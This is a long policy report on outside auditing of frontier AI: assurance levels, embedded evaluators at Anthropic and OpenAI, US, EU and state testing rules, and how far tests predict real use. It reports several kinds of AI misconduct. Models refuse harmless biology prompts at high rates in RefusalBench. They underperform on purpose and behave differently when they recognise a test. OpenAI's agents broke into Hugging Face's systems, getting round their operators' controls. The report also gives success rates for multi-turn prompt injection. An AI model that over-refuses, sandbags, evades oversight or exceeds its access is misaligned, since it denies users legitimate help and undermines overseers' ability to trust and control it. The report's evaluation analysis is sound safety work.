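With black-box access, testers can only send requests to a model and read its answers. This is enough to prove that a jailbreak works, but it reveals little about why the model behaves that way. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors should also look inside the model. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, worked on the paper with academics.

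OpenAI has given some testers models with fewer safeguards. Other testers have read a model's written reasoning, which may show that it is underperforming on purpose. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training as well, including intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received and the developer's response to warning signs. A finished model may have learned to hide something that an earlier version did openly.

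Sometimes outsiders can learn more by checking a developer's experiment than by running their own. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few other groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. The assessors' advice changed the final experiment, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it rejected and why.

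### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Miles Brundage was also the lead author of the 2020 paper on red teams and bounties.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, much of it from the company's own statements | Checks claims about a particular system | Best current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
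| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Relies less on the company's word and assesses risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Tests assumptions that auditors at lower levels accept | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive | Rules out any deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

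The scale covers companies as well as models because Brundage and colleagues think that testing a model alone can lead to an "abstraction error", a wrong conclusion about the whole from a test of one part. In their view, risk comes from how digital systems, computing hardware and a company's governance interact.

Testing a model can be enough to disprove a claim about the company that developed it, but not to prove it. Suppose a developer claims that criminals can't use its best model to attack hospitals, and testers find that the model refuses every such request. The claim is still false if a thief can copy the weights and train the refusals away. Harm can also come from a model that nobody outside the company uses, as in the Hugging Face incident.

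The rating of current practice reflects how outsiders worked at the time. Most relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers gave deeper access, they used individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Auditors in that position have to accept a good deal without being able to verify it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of single models. Developers provided their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. But the companies supplied much of the evidence and approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

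Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 out of reach for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception without exposing the company's secrets, auditors would have to confirm, for example, that they had tested the model the company really uses, that its records were complete and that it had no secret training run. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot audits to develop suitable methods.

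Staffing is also a problem. NPR quotes an estimate that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had far worse judgement than human researchers. Auditors who work this way may miss deliberate deception.

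### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

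Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Reuters mentions no waiting period before publication.

Evaluators working with Anthropic fall into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

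METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks after the announcement, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

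The same report states that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. The broader right may have applied only to this report.

An evaluator can review evidence on behalf of readers who can't see it. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. This only helps readers who trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence matters more as Anthropic redacts more.

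### Four assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes their tasks, and several of the organisations have published their own terms.

| Assessor | Task | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, six people | Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
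| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Covers one training run; a broader study of monitoring is still under negotiation |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Not given | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

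All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Constantin (2026) had already reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company wanted time to address findings before publication. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions, which attackers can't exploit.

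OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms. Transluce has to show OpenAI its report before release, and it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted version of the report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will see results on internal-only models that the public won't.

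These terms improve on those of a pilot at OpenAI in the summer, when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to review the company's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers wrote 61 pages for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose any redactions.

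OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are tighter than Anthropic's. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

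An employee who knows of a problem may therefore find it hard to tell an assessor in confidence. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, one of whom had been the technical contact for outside evaluators after the Hugging Face incident. The stated reason, according to thezvi, was improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Fair or not, the dismissals probably made other employees more cautious.

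OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. OpenAI replied to critics that no standard for embedded assessments exists yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It also said it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If he is right, Apollo may be unable to answer its main questions, and the most useful part of its report could be its account of what it could not examine.

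### Where the arrangements fall on the scale

The assurance levels predate these arrangements, so placing the arrangements on the scale requires interpretation. METR's work at Anthropic appears to reach level 2. The team can use internal systems and question staff without relying on the company to select the evidence, and its reports can cover Anthropic's practices as well as its models. The work falls short of level 3 because the team can't see some information and six people can't examine every relevant system and process.

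OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR and Transluce look more like strong versions of level 1. As at level 2, the assessors get more non-public information than most outsiders have had, including unreleased models and training records. But each studies a narrow question within limits OpenAI sets, and none is responsible for checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Goodfire's work doesn't fit the scale well, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models.

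The level describes what an auditor can establish, which may be more than the public can read. METR's November report, for example, could rest on level 2 evidence but give readers little more than a conclusion.

### The case for limits on access

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, since evaluators who learn how one company trains its models may later work for a rival or assess one. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic gives this reason for withholding model architecture, though it will generally try to share such details when they matter enough. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work either. Too much openness could also make the world less safe if it helped less careful developers catch up.

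Every organisation with access is another target for thieves. In 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents, one in which attackers stole a key to public models and one in which attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a small nonprofit may struggle to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. Assessors who work on company computers in company offices, as the METR team at Anthropic does, create less of this risk.

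Testing also takes time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two to three months after GPT-6 Astra, and the 20 business days suggested in AEF-1 would take up at least about a third of that gap. But developers use their models internally before release, so outsiders could often start testing then without delaying the release.

Evaluators need secrecy too, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based methods that could protect both the model and the test. OpenAI already offers some testers an arrangement under which it keeps no record of their data, but they have to trust OpenAI to honour it.

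These are good reasons to control how outsiders handle information, but they don't justify giving a developer a general right to decide what outsiders study or whom they interview. An evaluator who works on a locked-down computer and signs a strict confidentiality agreement can still choose which questions to investigate.

### Should developers choose and pay their assessors?

A developer that chooses its assessor can influence the result without putting pressure on anyone. Suppose that a safeguard is inadequate, and that each of five honest evaluators has an independent 30 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. If the developer picks one at random, the chance of a wrong approval is 30 per cent. If it knows them well enough to pick the most lenient, the chance is:

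1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83, or 83 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and real developers can't predict evaluators' judgements that well. But they can learn a lot from past reports, and a developer that negotiates separate terms with each evaluator can give the most access to the one it finds easiest to work with.

Paid assessors who want another contract also have a reason to avoid a harsh report. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on results doesn't remove this pressure, since the company still decides whom to hire next time. Other business ties can have the same effect. Anthropic has brought in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, which also partners with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict.

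Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down an offer of that size suggests some independence, but a company that might later sell itself to OpenAI has a strong interest in staying on good terms with it.

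Developers can fairly reply that they need to screen people who will see their secrets, and that an assessor chosen at random might lack the necessary skill. The pool of experts is small. Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies before. A rule that excluded everyone with a past connection could leave the work to people who don't understand it.

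Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards that would keep these experts available:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- They would wait for a cooling-off period when they moved between auditing and industry.
- Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, the US accounting body, would check the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation.

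The paper also recommends new ways to pay auditors, so that they depend less on the companies they check. For example, developers could contribute to a common fund, and a separate body could choose a qualified assessor and pay them from it. The developer could still object to an individual on security grounds. This would work only if developers had to accept the assessor, because under a voluntary scheme a company that disliked the choice could refuse access.

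## What do laws and government schemes require?

The European Union (EU) requires developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate and adversarially test them, and it can fine those that don't. In the United States, federal testing is voluntary. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Neither the EU nor the United States requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

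### The US executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It provides for one kind of test, a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention red teaming or bug bounties, and its benchmark does not cover biology.

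Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They may learn little from this, because agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The firm also points out that a developer has limited means to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the standard is undefined.

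A bad result has no set consequence. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release, but this limits only what agencies can do under that section. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking capabilities. In June the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. A law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may become almost compulsory in practice, since a developer that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on security grounds.

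The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if the developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

### What the agencies have issued since

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House said on 3 August that it was final. Wang's (2026) *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The order calls for a classified benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret, so the White House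 could presumably have published at least the procedure.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes public guidance with ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get round their operators' controls during training or testing. The recommended steps include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. OpenAI's agents caused an incident of this kind when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

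In late September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump in which they agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

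### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI runs a separate voluntary scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match the administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

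The agreements allow tests before and after release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can join, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. It concentrates on hacking, biology and chemical weapons, but also red-teams finished products such as ChatGPT Agent.

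No law requires a developer to act on CAISI's findings. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so an administration could close it or change its task without asking Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

CAISI's position has weakened as its workload has grown. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

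### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must also explain how they use outside assessors.

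When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and details that would compromise security, but must describe and justify the redactions. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The law does not specify any test, and a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

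The law mainly makes a developer's own framework binding. A company that breaks its published promises, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of any large developer's revenue, so a single fine would not deter a profitable release, though the lawsuit and the publicity might. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks were already vague.

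New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's law closely, but its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law lets officials stop a release because a model did badly in a test.

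### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring testing itself. The requirement applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. Foreign developers have to comply if they offer such a model in the EU.

Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and carry out and document adversarial testing. Their own staff can do all of this. The developers must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

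The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that haven't signed must show that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories have to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The code lists question sets, agent tasks, red teaming and uplift studies for evaluating a model, and bug bounties for learning about problems after release. It also calls for elicitation strong enough to match what a real attacker could achieve.

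The code is stricter than the Act about outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, though they choose the evaluators themselves. A signatory is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory looked for evaluators early and could not find any with the right skills. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exemption could come up often.

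Signatories normally send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. The public may get only a summary. The AI Office does not have to approve the report first, so a developer can release a model that the office later finds inadequate.

The EU AI Act's testing duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models.

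The Commission can now demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, so the financial risk is far greater than in California.

### The Paris Call and NIST's guidance

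Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that skips outside testing can say it was not appropriate, so the promise adds little for signatories that already have duties under the EU's code. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

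NIST's guidance is voluntary as well. Its generative AI profile, from July 2024, recommends red teaming and testing before release, and lists help with chemical or biological weapons among 12 risks. Because the profile is written for organisations of all kinds, much of it concerns everyday problems such as false answers and privacy.

NIST's newer drafts deal with how to run a test well. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers tests that software can run and score. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations building their own evaluations. In late November, NIST invited comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). These documents could matter more than their voluntary status suggests, because any law that makes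 testing compulsory will need an agreed definition of a good test.

### Should testing be compulsory?

OpenAI has asked for binding rules. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework with CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, explains that CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it. In September OpenAI again urged Congress to act, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough once AI speeds up its own development.

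Other proposals would give the government more power. The Institute for Security and Technology contrasts OpenAI's plan with one that Anthropic published eight days later. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describe two bills in Congress.

| Proposal | Who would test or audit | What could stop a release |
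|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with private assessors | No test result |
| Anthropic's framework | A regime modelled on aviation safety | Failing the tests |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with independent auditors | An emergency order, if catastrophe is imminent |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Not carrying out the NSA's recommendations |

Under OpenAI's plan and the American AI Security Act, the developer could go ahead if the government runs out of time to test a model. The bill gives the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30 more. If officials are short of staff, a rule like this lets untested models through, while the opposite rule would effectively ban them.

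CAISI's $10 million budget limits how thoroughly it can test models. If five developers each released a model every ten weeks, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, CAISI would have 26 models to test each year and about $385,000 for each, assuming it did nothing else. It has already handled a comparable number of evaluations, so it could probably test every release in some way. Testing each one thoroughly, in several domains and with strong elicitation, would be much harder.

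Opponents of compulsory testing argue that it would slow innovation. According to Mondaq, earlier drafts of the executive order reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, which is longer than the ten-week gap in the example above. A 30-day review is easier to accommodate. It delays each release but need not reduce the number of releases, because the developer can work on the next model during the review. The delay also reduces safety if defenders have to wait for a model that would help them find flaws.

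Compulsory tests could also favour large firms. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. California exempts small companies from its main duties, but a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous. Requiring tests for every model above a set level of capability, and paying for them from public funds, would deal with both problems, but would make the government's capacity even more important.

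The worry about political pressure has the most evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that officials pushed out a new CAISI director after four days in April, amid White House concern about his past at Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its model's restrictions on autonomous weapons. CAISI's staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. An administration that could delay a model's release might use that power to win an unrelated dispute, or treat a company it favours leniently. Some people think closer ties to the White House might help CAISI by bringing it more money and attention.

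Keeping the tests voluntary does not remove this danger, since the administration made Anthropic suspend a model when there was no law on testing. A statute could reduce it by requiring published criteria, firm deadlines and a right of appeal. The criteria would be hard to write today. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and that OpenAI's blueprint relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. If Congress overrode state laws before the federal tests were ready, developers could for a time be subject to neither the state laws nor the tests.

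The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes smaller changes that would keep the executive order's scheme voluntary. Its main objection is that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. It also calls for NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access.

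These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. But several work for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking, than of the companies. They could still catch technical errors. Publishing criteria for trusted partners would be a simpler improvement. A hospital or small utility could then see how to qualify.

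Congress may choose a stronger scheme. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors is rewriting it to override only less strict state laws. President Trump could veto the bill. Bug bounties have played little part in the debate, though a separate bill would support voluntary reports of AI flaws.

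### The regimes compared

| Regime | Covers | Practices named | Outside testing | Timing | Who sees results | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified hacking threshold, if developers volunteer | Capability evaluation | By government | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Agencies; developers "as appropriate" | Nothing specified |
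| CAISI agreements | Five large US developers | Capability evaluation; some red teaming in practice | By government | Before and after release | CAISI and the developer; little now public | No legal duty to act |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Capability assessment | Optional, but must disclose | Report at release | Public summary; state office for internal use | Up to $1 million for breaking the law or the framework |
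| RAISE Act (New York) | Much as in California | Capability assessment | Optional, but must disclose | From January 2027 | Public summary; state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluation, adversarial testing | Not required | Throughout the model's life | AI Office | Fines up to 3% of turnover; restriction or recall |
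| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | All three | Required, with two exceptions | Report normally due by release | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Enforcement under the Act |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | Outside testing in general | "Where appropriate" | No deadline | Signatories share incident alerts | Nothing |
| NIST generative AI profile | Any organisation that adopts it | Red teaming, evaluation | Suggested | Before and after release | The organisation decides | Nothing |

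## Do the tests predict how a model behaves in use?

Tests can predict a model's common faults fairly well if testers replay real conversations. OpenAI did this with several models, and its forecasts of how often a fault would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Most safety tests instead use artificial prompts, which models can usually recognise as tests. Neither approach gives a reliable estimate of how often very rare harms occur.

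Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem grows as testers move from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together.

### How a good result can mislead

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Practice it affects most |
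|---|---|---|
| Poor stand-in | The test measures something other than the harm | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
| Unrepresentative prompts | People use or attack the model in ways the testers did not try | Red teaming |
| Leaked answers | The model saw the questions in training | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
| Grading errors | Software or staff score answers wrongly | Red teaming with automated grading |
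| Recognised test | The model notices the test and behaves differently | Dangerous-capability evaluations |

Of the three methods, capability evaluations are the most likely to mispredict how a model behaves in use, because they rely on stand-in tasks and often on fixed questions. A developer may also use a low score to justify weaker protections, when the score may be low only because the testers failed to draw out the model's full capability or because the model held back.

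A red team that finds a working jailbreak has found a real flaw, whether or not the model detected the test. The team's estimate of how often attacks succeed is less reliable, and it also depends on how many attempts the team made. Leaked answers and test recognition affect bug bounties least, because hunters write their own prompts and often attack the live product, but grading errors can still affect the results.

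### Refusing is not the same as being safe

*RefusalBench* gives models biology prompts that range from harmless to clearly dangerous. Nine models refused at least 95 per cent of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless ones ran from 3 per cent for Grok 4.20 to 91 per cent for Kimi K2.6. A test with only dangerous prompts would have given all nine nearly the same score and would not have shown that a biologist could hardly use Kimi K2.6 for ordinary work.

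*RefusalBench* corrects for this by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on prompts that a model should refuse. If Grok and Kimi each refused 95 per cent of the prompts they should refuse, Grok would score 0.92 and Kimi 0.04. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that also rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A combined score is harder to raise by refusing everything, but readers still need the separate rates to see whether a model is too strict or too lax.

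Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticises refusal rates on similar grounds. Its recommendations are based on the company's own experience of testing, not on a controlled experiment. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. By that definition, refusing can be the wrong answer. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a refusal test, but it would fail a user in crisis who needs sympathy and directions to human help.

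In biology and hacking, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that would enable harm. Testers therefore have to count both harmful answers and needless refusals. They also need specialists, such as psychologists or biologists, to decide what a good answer is. Such tests take longer and cost more to write than a list of forbidden questions, and the specialists may disagree.

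### Harm that develops over a conversation

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) noted that most safety tests evaluated individual responses to prompts that researchers had written. Tests with longer conversations were usually designed around a malicious user, so they could miss harm that develops when nobody intends it.

Cisco's 2026 study shows how much the choice matters. It tested 15 models with about 30,000 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates for the attacks:

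| Model | Single prompt | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Amazon's Nova Micro looks far weaker than Gemini 3 Pro on single prompts but far stronger in longer conversations. A customer who compared only their single-prompt results could easily choose the wrong model.

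Part of the increase for the other models probably comes from repetition. The longer conversations contained about five attacking messages on average. If each message had the same independent chance of success as a single prompt, at least one of the five would succeed about 13 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 63 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. That would account for half of the success rate against GPT-5.4 and most of the rate against Gemini. The calculation is rough because it treats all prompts as equally likely to succeed. It also wrongly predicts near-certain success against Nova Micro, so the two sets of attacks must have differed in more than length.

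Settings also affect the results. Grok's rate in longer conversations fell from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent when the testers turned on its reasoning mode. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco found no public benchmark or model documentation reporting this kind of difference. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if customers conclude that models need extra protection. Buyers can still use the comparison without accepting that conclusion.

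Anthropic's example of gradual escalation is a romance scam. A user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and each question looks harmless. According to Business Standard, only the whole conversation shows that the user may be targeting vulnerable people.

Anthropic addresses this problem by having a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says, so each conversation can develop differently. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives any inappropriate reply.

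The rule is sensible, since one harmful answer may be all a scammer needs, but it makes the failure rate depend on the length of the conversation. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of giving a bad reply each time would fail about 10 per cent of conversations with five replies and 33 per cent of those with twenty. Two developers could therefore report very different rates for equally safe models. The simulated user may also be more persistent than most people, or less inventive than a real scammer.

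Anthropic asks developers to report their test settings and statistical uncertainty so that others can reproduce the results. It also asks them to separate tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused that behaviour. For instance, a new model may score better than the old one because of its safety training or because it misunderstands more of the questions.

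Some of the advice conflicts. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access after its own incidents. This made testing safer but less like real use, where many agents have internet access.

### Leaked answers, wrong grades and the wrong model

If test questions appear in a model's training data, the model may remember the answers. Suppose it can truly solve half the questions and has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of them. Its score will be:

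0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, or 65 per cent.

Developers can rarely measure this inflation directly because they would need to know how the model would have scored without the leak. Instead, they can test the model on fresh questions, as OpenAI did after GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Astra's strong results on the fresh questions suggest that its skill did not come entirely from a leak.

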